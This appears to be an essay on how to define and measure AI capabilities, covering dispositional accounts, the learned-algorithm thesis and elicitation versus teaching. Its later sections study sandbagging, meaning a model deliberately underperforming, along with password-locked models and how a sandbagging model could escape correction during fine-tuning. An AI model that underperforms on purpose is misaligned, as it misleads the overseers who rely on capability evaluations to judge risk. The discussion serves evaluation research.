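Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a capability to fragility. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck hard enough, even if nobody ever strikes it. Properties like this are called *dispositions*. We measure fragility by finding the force at which the glass breaks, and in the same way, Voudouris and colleagues would measure a capability by finding how success changes as a task becomes more demanding. They write this as

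p(v | π, θ),

the probability of the behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. For arithmetic, v is a correct answer, and π might include the number of steps, the number of digits and how complicated the carrying is.

Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities from *propensities*, which depend on incentives rather than difficulty. For example, whether a model gives dangerous advice may depend on how the user justifies the request or whether anyone seems to be watching. Harding and Sharadin draw roughly the same distinction by separating how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries. But their definition gives a yes or no answer, while Voudouris and colleagues produce a curve, which is more informative for a model that adds short numbers well and long ones badly.

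They object to reducing this curve to a single score. Suppose we measure the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of them respond, we could report a temperature of 62.5%. The number would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would also depend on which indicators we used. They think a score of 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems has the same defect.

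Item response theory estimates the ability θ of each model and the difficulty b of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)), so a model whose ability is 1 above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. Voudouris and colleagues object that if difficulty is estimated only from the failures of the models tested, it does not explain why a question is hard, and it changes when stronger models are added. They want researchers to define difficulty beforehand by features of the task, such as the number of digits.

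On their account, something in the system must cause the behaviour, but we don't need to know how it does so. We can test a model to find the number of digits at which it starts to fail, without examining its internals. They also hope that the resulting curves will let us predict performance beyond the range we have tested, including on tasks that are too dangerous to try.

That hope is harder to justify if we don't know the mechanism. For example, a stored-answer adder that covers numbers of up to three digits could have just enough wrong entries to match the accuracy of a column adder that makes a mistake in one column out of every thousand.

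| Digits in each number | Column adder | Stored answers up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 0% |

Both machines produce the same curve on tests with up to three digits, but extending that curve to longer numbers predicts only one machine's performance correctly and is badly wrong about the other's. Voudouris and colleagues could reply that researchers should also vary whatever makes a stored table fail, but researchers would need at least a hypothesis about the mechanism to know what to vary.

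### The learned-algorithm thesis

This suggests a stronger view, that a model has a capability only if its learned algorithm, run as it is, produces the behaviour under admissible conditions. "Run as it is" means that nobody changes the weights or sets internal states by hand. With a complex alignment map, researchers could make even an untrained language model output the right name in a story, but nobody would conclude that it could follow the story. "Admissible" conditions exclude prompts and tools that do the task for the model.

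The main argument for the thesis has three premises.

1. A claim that a model has a capability covers cases nobody has tested.
2. To extend the claim to those cases, we need a reason to expect success there.
3. The process that produced the earlier successes supplies that reason.

Huang and colleagues say that researchers commonly make a related assumption, that a model generalises on a task if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for that task.

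Even if all three premises are true, they show only what would justify us in saying that a model has a capability, while the thesis is about what makes that statement true. A model could have a capability that nobody had good reason to attribute to it, just as glass was fragile before anyone knew about molecular bonds.

The dispositional account provides a better argument for the thesis. If a capability is a disposition, something in the model must, together with the conditions, cause the behaviour. Once training is over, the model contributes its weights and architecture, and the learned algorithm is the procedure they carry out. So if the model would succeed on a new sum under admissible conditions, the learned algorithm would produce the answer.

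The thesis is plausible on this reading partly because even an untidy procedure counts as a learned algorithm. A stricter version would require a *particular* algorithm, such as the column method, and that version is false for the same reason that it would be chauvinistic to call Block's Martians unintelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that successful outputs are not enough to attribute a competence in the human sense, and proposes to show this by matching a model's results with systems that have no cognition. This is a good argument against inferring a human process from human-like answers, but it doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to produce those answers.

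### A table with every answer

The stored-answer adder has all 10,000 two-digit sums in its table. If we test every one, there are no new sums left for the first premise to cover. The claim that the machine can add two-digit numbers would then go only modestly beyond our tests, to later occasions and other ways of asking. The machine has the capability according to the thesis, because its algorithm is to look up an entry, and this gives the right answer every time. Harding and Sharadin take the same view in their footnote about memorising every vase. Huang and colleagues define the correct function for recalling facts as a lookup table, and it is hard to see what else we could require of a model that recalls the capitals of countries.

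The table does support the third premise, because how much we can learn from a test depends heavily on the process. Suppose an adder has one wrong entry, and we try 100 sums at random. In the stored-answer adder, the wrong entry affects one sum in 10,000, so we have a 1% chance of finding it. In the column adder, a wrong entry for 7 + 4 affects 155 sums, so our chance is about 79%. If we know that a machine is a column adder, the 128 sums that were enough to teach it are also enough to test it, unless two faults cancel out. If it is a stored-answer adder, we learn almost nothing about its other entries from the same 128 successes, unless we know how somebody compiled the table.

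### Reliable behaviour with an unknown mechanism

Most people who use a calculator don't know how it works, but they are still right to believe that it can multiply. So the third premise is false if it means that *only* knowledge of the process can justify an extension.

Random sampling can also justify conclusions about sums we haven't tested. If we draw 1,000 sums at random from a fixed collection and a model gets all of them right, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of the collection. If it failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. This reasoning assumes nothing about the mechanism, so it works equally well whether the model adds column by column, looks up answers in a table or does some of each.

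But it applies only to the collection we drew the sums from, not to longer numbers, unfamiliar wording or a new currency sign, which are often the cases we care about. For changes like these, Huang and colleagues made their best predictions using variables in the algorithm proposed for the model. Many internal features predicted success on familiar questions, but very few still did on altered ones, and most of those affected the model's answers. This supports a weaker form of the third premise, that knowing the process is most useful when new cases differ systematically from the old ones.

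### Mixtures and disputed algorithms

A network that adds by combining many rough rules can also satisfy the thesis. A capability doesn't require the "single coherent algorithm" that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* contrasts with heuristic neurons. It requires that the rules together give the right answers over the range that the claim covers. The estimating adder's two rough rules are enough for every two-digit sum, but BERT's word-overlap rule fails on part of the task that people credited BERT with.

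GPT-J gets 80.5% of two-digit sums right, so it fails on about 1,950 of the 10,000. Whether it "can add" depends on how much success we require. Jaster rejects both the possibility view and the simple conditional view of abilities. She proposes that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations, and what is sufficient can vary with the context. GPT-J might be good enough for a rough estimate of a bill but far too unreliable for keeping accounts, and there is no further fact about whether it can really add.

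Mixtures also affect how broadly we should describe a capability. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons that mattered most for each arithmetic operation were specific to that operation. A model's success at addition is therefore limited evidence that it will succeed at division, even though both are arithmetic.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm GPT-J uses for addition. Nikankin and colleagues attribute its sums to a bag of heuristics, and Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute them to rotating a helix. The figure of 80.5% is compatible with both accounts. So is the thesis, because it requires only that whatever is in the weights produces the answers, not that anyone has identified it. The thesis also holds when two algorithms both match the network under intervention, as in the XOR networks, as long as they predict the same answers.

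Rival accounts of how a model does a task may make different predictions about untested inputs, and then the dispute between them matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and found a sharp break in the representations at 100. They take this to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Even if they are right about two-digit sums, we would need more evidence to extend their account to 123 + 456.

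The thesis is defensible as a definition but much less useful as a test. We can often establish that a model has a capability without knowing the algorithm behind it, and people who agree about the capability may disagree about the algorithm for years.

### Using a map and making one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) examines how far a known mechanism lets us extend a claim. One example is a system that stores an accurate map of six places as a table of which places are directly connected. To find a route, the system lists the neighbours of the starting place, then the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on, recording how it first reached each place. It reaches places in order of distance, so the first route it records to any place is a shortest one, and it finds every place that can be reached.

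This argument covers routes that nobody has asked the system to find, as well as other maps, provided they are accurate and the system runs the procedure correctly. Six places have 15 possible connections, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible maps, and we don't need to test the system on each one. The argument is the strongest support for the third premise, because we know the mechanism and can prove that it works.

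The argument doesn't show that the system can make a map. Wu imagines two systems with the same map and the same search procedure. Both then receive a complete report of the connections in a new place. One stores the report as a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. Before the report arrived, they would have given the same answer to every question about the old map, so no test of route-finding could have distinguished them.

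Learning from a description also differs from learning from examples. In Wu's second example, devices have four features, each present or absent, and one of six rules determines which devices belong to a category. A system might be able to apply any of the six rules as soon as someone states it, but be unable to work out the rule from labelled devices, even when six well-chosen examples would identify it.

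| What we have established | What we can credit | What needs further support |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects its output | Recognising that thing across such presentations | Learning to recognise something new |
| It applies a rule or structure in a way that we know to be correct under certain conditions | Using the rule throughout that range, including on untested cases | Discovering the rule |
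| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning from descriptions | Learning from examples |
| It repeatedly learns from examples that identify the answer | Learning from examples of that kind | Choosing which examples to collect |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned after certain interruptions | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer or in other settings |

The evidence about OthelloGPT's internal board belongs in the second row. It supports the claim that the model uses a board to predict moves, but not the claim that the model could work out the rules of another game from examples. Training produced the board from lists of moves, but the trained model alone is a different system from the model together with its training program.

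Wu allows that repeated success or a good explanation can justify a claim in any row, even when we don't know the mechanism. This seems right, and it further limits the thesis. Knowing that a learned algorithm gives correct routes is an excellent reason to expect more correct routes, but it gives us little reason to credit the model with the related abilities we would expect in a person who could read a map.

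### A proof with no earlier copy

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

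Most of the usual explanations of accidental success fail here. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because none existed, although it may well have reused known lemmas and methods. Luck is a poor explanation too, because UNIFORM would have one chance in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of producing a particular text of 1,000 tokens, and hardly any texts are valid proofs of anything. The proof also can't be right for the wrong reasons, as BERT's answers were, because the reasons are part of the proof and Lean checks them.

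We can't tell from the proof how Claude found it. Claude might have tried a vast number of steps and kept those that Lean accepted, adapted strategies from other areas of mathematics, or used some method that nobody has described. Any of these could have produced the same 17 million lines. Rough heuristics might have guided the search, since Lean can reject their mistakes, and rejected steps don't appear in the finished proof.

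It is also not obvious whether the capability belongs to Claude alone or to Claude working with Alpöge. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach and said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what the two could do together. To find out what Claude could have done alone, we would have to test it without Alpöge's guidance or examine what each of them contributed.

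One valid proof can be enough to show that a system can prove a particular theorem, since failed attempts waste only time. It is weaker evidence that the system can prove other theorems. We would expect the system to do well on problems that similar methods can solve, but we can't tell which problems those are without knowing how it found the proof. Proving the Riemann hypothesis also wouldn't let us estimate the system's success rate on open problems, because that one problem isn't a random sample of them.

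## Revealing a capability and adding one

Alpöge's guidance could have helped Claude use methods it already had, or it could have supplied ideas that Claude lacked. The same uncertainty arises whenever a model succeeds only after a better prompt or extra training. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show a capability it already has, and *teaching* means giving it a new one. We can't tell from the success alone which of these happened, because the right prompt or enough training can produce almost any behaviour. For example, a prompt can contain the answers, and a large network can memorise 10,000 sums whether or not it could add before.

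Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues therefore consider only "reasonable" prompts when they ask whether a model has a capability (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). If the task is to translate single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a dictionary is not. Some prompts are hard to classify, such as a description of the column method of addition. A model that adds correctly after reading it could already read digits and follow instructions, but perhaps it couldn't add.

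Trying many reasonable prompts also gives a model many chances to succeed by luck. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asks models the same questions in several wordings. It counts a question as latent knowledge if the model answers any wording correctly, and compares this score with stricter ones. The gap was widest for models of medium ability, and guessing can account for part of such a gap. A model that guesses independently among four options for each wording gets at least one of ten wordings right 94% of the time.

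### A table, a rule and a password

We can try to separate elicitation from teaching by comparing how much information we supply with how much the model can then do. Two-digit addition has 199 possible totals, so specifying one takes log₂ 199 = 7.64 bits if we treat them as equally likely, and a full table of 10,000 answers takes about 76,000 bits. But if the model can already carry out four operations, specifying which one we want takes only 2 bits. If it then gets all 10,000 sums right, nearly all the information it needed was already in the model.

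A short rule doesn't show that the machine could already add, because a short rule can also teach it to add. Imagine a column adder whose shared table is blank. Each of the 200 entries holds one of ten digits and one of two carries, which takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so the whole table takes 864 bits. Filling it in teaches the machine to add with about a ninetieth of the bits in the full list of answers. A machine that can count needs even fewer bits, enough for a rule to start at the first number and count up as many times as the second.

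Revealing a capability can also require a lot of information. A random password of 200 letters contains 940 bits, more than the column table, but typing it into a locked calculator only gives access to arithmetic the calculator could already do.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a measure of this kind for fine-tuning. They imagine that Alice has a set of training questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both start with the same model. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way before Alice sends the next one. After n answers,

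excess description length = total cost of the n answers − n × average cost of a new answer under the final model.

The first term is everything Alice had to send. The second is what she would have had to send for the same answers if the model had been fully trained from the start. The difference measures how much the model learned from the data about predicting new cases.

We can calculate this for two machines that begin by giving all 199 totals equal probability. One can already add and needs a single example to show that we want sums. The other has an empty table of answers and fills in one entry for each new example. Its new questions come from all 10,000 sums, including those already in its table.

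| Training examples | Can already add: total bits | Bits per example | Empty table: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.64 | 7.64 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 7.64 | 0.076 | 7.64 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | 0.0076 | 764 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 7.64 | 0.0008 | 76,400 | 7.64 |

The number of bits per example falls for the machine that could already add and rises for the one that is learning a table. Donoway and colleagues report a similar contrast in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. As the amount of data grew, the number of bits per example fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an existing capability, but rose for a time when fine-tuning taught a new one.

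In their most convincing test, they first taught a model a relevant skill themselves, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. The information the model then needed for the target task fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed to the one for elicitation. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses the same measure. It reports that a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance, while teaching a new capability took orders of magnitude more bits.

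This is good evidence that a model with the capability needs little information, but weaker evidence that a model needing little information already had the capability. A column adder with a blank table could learn to add from the 128 well-chosen sums described earlier, which contain roughly 1,000 bits. This would clearly be teaching it a new capability, although it takes far less information than the full table.

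The measure doesn't count memorisation as a general ability. If the training answers are random, a model may memorise them, but this doesn't help it predict new random answers, so the measure is zero. Donoway and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the answers in real training data.

A single decisive example is harder to interpret. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to 1,024 possible rules, and only one of them answers "yes" to a question. Learning that the answer is "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits of information, even though a yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit on average. Donoway and colleagues use cases like this to explain why one example can be enough for elicitation. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example shows which kind of response we want. But an example can also select a rule that the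 learner has never used, in which case it is less clear that the learner already had the capability.

When a model has to learn an output format along with a new task, teaching can look like elicitation. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", the model learns the phrase quickly and then learns the task slowly, so the bits per example fall at first, as they do in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also note that the measure depends on the training method and doesn't show how a model makes its predictions.

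### Counting the weights that have to change

Another measure is the number of weights that have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only small, randomly chosen sets of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

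We can roughly convert these numbers to bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 100 weights hold 200 bits, while the full table of sums needs about 38,000 weights. Even at 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, so the models can't have recovered half the difference by storing thousands of separate answers. But 10,000 weights could hold the column table more than twenty times over, so the last part of the improvement could include learning new rules.

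The count is less informative than excess description length in the three simple cases. With random answers, full fine-tuning doesn't improve performance on new questions, so there is no difference to recover. The count also ignores how much data the training used, so it is the same whether training 50 weights takes one decisive example or a million ordinary ones. If the original model scores lower because it uses the wrong format, changing a few weights may recover much of the difference without affecting its ability at the task. Researchers should therefore start from a prompt that already gets the format right.

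Donoway and colleagues combine the two measures. Methods that train only some of the weights began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, and above 1 bit for teaching. The researchers don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

### What a model could already reach

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's *accessible support* as the behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours that were accessible before training more likely, and creation if it makes new ones accessible. Counting every possible behaviour would include almost everything, because a language model gives almost every text some probability.

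They describe training with a formula that resembles the one for free energy in physics. If training rewards good answers but penalises departures from the original model, the ideal result is

new probability = original probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ a constant,

where a larger β means a stronger penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the correct solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If it originally appeared once in 1,000 attempts, it now appears in 96% of them. If it originally appeared once in a trillion attempts, it still appears only about twice in 100 million. A dramatic improvement can therefore be elicitation.

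A model can't reach some solutions because they need a long series of unlikely steps. Li and Liu think that training can create a capability in these cases if it is combined with search, tools or rewards for individual steps. On their view, whether reinforcement learning or imitation of examples elicits a capability or teaches one depends on where the training examples come from.

The account handles format and decisive examples easily. Learning a format usually makes an accessible behaviour more reliable, and the number of examples doesn't matter if the model could already produce the behaviour. Random answers are harder for the account to handle. A machine that guesses among the 199 totals has a 72% chance of getting any particular sum right at least once in 256 attempts, but almost no chance of producing a complete list of 10,000 right answers, or any particular list of 10,000 random ones.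 Whether training on such a list adds a capability therefore depends on whether the behaviour is a single answer or the whole list. The whole list seems the better choice, because having a capability means succeeding reliably across many queries.

Li and Liu don't test their account with experiments or propose a fixed way to measure accessible support. They accept that this support depends on the budget, so something that counts as creation with 256 attempts may count as elicitation with a million.

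### Recovering capabilities that researchers have hidden

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models in which they have hidden a capability, so they know what a perfect method would find. Greenblatt and colleagues used models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and tried to recover that performance without the password.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of long answers | One demonstration often recovered most of the performance |
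| Fine-tuning on correct multiple-choice answers | Recovery took a few hundred examples |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations | Performance rose above the weaker model's but often stayed far below the hidden level |
| Reinforcement learning from a fairly good start | It recovered most of the performance on programming and on finding faults in programs |
| Reinforcement learning from a very poor start | It was slow or failed, as with mathematics |

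One demonstration could hardly teach a model to program, so these successes are consistent with the claim that elicitation needs little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in others, often even when the areas had different passwords. Demonstrations from a subject in which nothing was hidden were not very effective.

The failures are just as important, because the model had the capability each time. Reinforcement learning can reward good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. A model trained to imitate poor demonstrations may also learn to perform below its ability.

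Some methods leave the weights unchanged. In *prefilling*, for example, a researcher writes the first words of a response and lets the model continue. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this partly recovers a hidden capability without demonstrations.

Another method is *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations during a run. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested steering on ordinary models that had not yet gone through their later training. They compared the activations of a model with 4 billion weights before and after that training, and converted the difference into a vector for a model with 14 billion. Adding this vector raised the larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% it reached after its own later training.

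Balasubramanian and colleagues classify a capability as latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By this definition, whenever steering succeeds, it counts as elicitation. However, a steering vector can also supply information the model lacked, just as an unrestricted alignment map can supply an algorithm. The vector from the smaller model was the same for every question, so it worked more like a general instruction than a list of answers. This makes elicitation the more plausible explanation, although a general instruction can also teach a model something new.

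Hidden-capability experiments may make elicitation look easier than it usually is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked capabilities may be easier to elicit than those of models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The models in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments were also specially trained on the hidden task, which may have made good performance easier to find. Small models whose capability was hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it.

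### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can check most answers in mathematics and programming, so this training needs no worked solutions there. Developers rely heavily on it to build reasoning models, but researchers disagree about whether it adds reasoning ability or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

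Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

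An imaginary test with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On a hard mathematics exam, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model solved. The original model also gave the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical ones, although this check used only two problems. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning improved performance at every number of attempts.

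A model can easily guess a correct numerical answer in 256 attempts, so getting one right answer among them can be a poor sign of reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. This is good evidence that the original models could sometimes reason their way to an answer.

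But a capability requires reliable success, and solving a problem once in 256 attempts isn't reliable. If a program can pick out the correct attempt, the model and the program together have the capability, but having one correct answer among 256 is of little use if nobody can recognise it. Training that raises the success rate from 0.4% to 90% may therefore give the model a capability even if it adds no new solution.

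Training can also make long solutions achievable just by making each step more reliable. In the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, a model that gets 99% of moves right has less than a 1% chance of producing even one perfect solution in 256 attempts. If training raises this to 99.9%, the model solves the puzzle in about a third of attempts. Before this training, each move was already easy for the model but it almost never produced a whole solution, so whether training only sharpens existing behaviour depends on whether we count moves or solutions.

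Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why standard training may not reach new solutions. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, training makes it more likely and the other seven less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, so the hardest problems have almost no effect on training.

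To remedy this, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can expand what a model solves, but the teacher supplied outside information, so the result is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found for imitation.

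The measures can also disagree about such a case. Sixty worked solutions are not much data, so by the information measure the models may already have been close to the capability. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) presents its reinforcement learning results as a challenge to the view that such training only sharpens a model, but it also attributes them to dormant capabilities the model already had.

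Newer evidence hasn't settled the question. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion weights, scored 2.1 points higher than the original when each had one attempt, but the original solved more problems when each had 64. Cai and colleagues cite other studies in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand what models could solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and their largest models had only 32 billion weights. The evidence suggests that standard reinforcement learning on small models mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about the much longer training of the strongest current models.

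### Looking for the same mechanism before and after

Internal evidence could help, since training can't have added a mechanism that was already there. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how language models keep track of which property belongs to which object in a text. Fine-tuning on arithmetic made a model much better at this. The model used the same circuit before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came from one step that had become more accurate.

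In another case, training put an existing representation to a new use. Reasoning models often *backtrack*, meaning they abandon a line of thought and return to an earlier step. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identified a direction in the original model's activations that caused backtracking when added to the reasoning model. Adding it to the original model had no such effect. The original model already had the representation but didn't use it to backtrack.

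A damaged column adder shows why this case is hard to classify. Suppose the wire that takes the carry from the ones column to the tens column is disconnected. The machine gets the 5,500 sums without that carry right and the other 4,500 wrong. Reconnecting the wire makes every sum correct. According to the learned-algorithm thesis, this repair adds a capability, even though nearly all of the mechanism was already there, because no admissible prompt could have made the damaged machine add 48 and 39 correctly. If we measured information or counted altered parts, the repair would look like elicitation because the change is tiny.

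If a prompt succeeds without supplying the method or the answer, the learned algorithm could already produce the behaviour, whereas if brief fine-tuning succeeds, the model may have had the capability or may only have been close to it. This uncertainty matters less for safety, since anyone who can train the model can add a capability it almost has with little training.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests whether reasoning models mainly learn when to use existing abilities. The base model writes the text, while signals from the reasoning model determine when to steer it towards particular kinds of reasoning. If the combination performs as well as the reasoning model, the base model may have lacked only the timing. However, the researchers fitted the steering vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors could do more than trigger an existing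 ability.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training a single steering vector at one layer often recovers a substantial fraction of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The improvement therefore probably doesn't depend on a large store of new facts, but training could still have added a short new rule. To exclude that possibility, researchers would have to find the mechanism in the original model and show that a suitable prompt can activate it.

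### What a failed elicitation supports

When elicitation fails, the capability may be absent, or the method may not have been good enough. Greenblatt and colleagues sometimes failed to elicit a capability from models that certainly had it.

Developers still use elicitation to estimate the most a model could do. The Alignment Forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* sets out the assumptions this requires. It focuses mainly on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer who can't rule out sandbagging needs reasons to believe three things before treating a low score after fine-tuning as the model's limit.

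1. **The model also underperforms on the training tasks.** Suppose a developer divides ten dangerous tasks equally between training and testing. If the model sandbags on only one and that task is in the test, training never corrects it.
2. **Training penalises the underperformance.** Human graders may not notice it if the model is better at the task than they are. Imitating human demonstrations may also be worse than the model's own strategies.
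3. **The penalty removes it.** There may be too few demonstrations, or the model may never try the strategy that reinforcement learning would reward.

If the worry is that people will misuse the model, the testers must also be at least as skilled and persistent as those people.

A failure to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the same method succeeds more often on models that have it. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a model has a capability, and elicitation never succeeds without it. If the method finds 95% of capabilities that are present, a failure reduces the probability to about 5%. If it finds only half, the probability is still about 33%.

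Researchers can help estimate this success rate by hiding a capability and then trying to recover it, but the estimate may be too high because deliberately hidden capabilities may be easier to recover than others. These experiments also can't test for abilities that researchers don't already know how to bring out.

A thorough but failed attempt at fine-tuning is more informative than a set of failed prompts because fine-tuning can either reveal a capability or teach it. If a model still can't add after several hundred good demonstrations, it probably couldn't add before, and learning to add would probably have taken more than one short rule. It might still succeed with better data, much longer training or a calculator.
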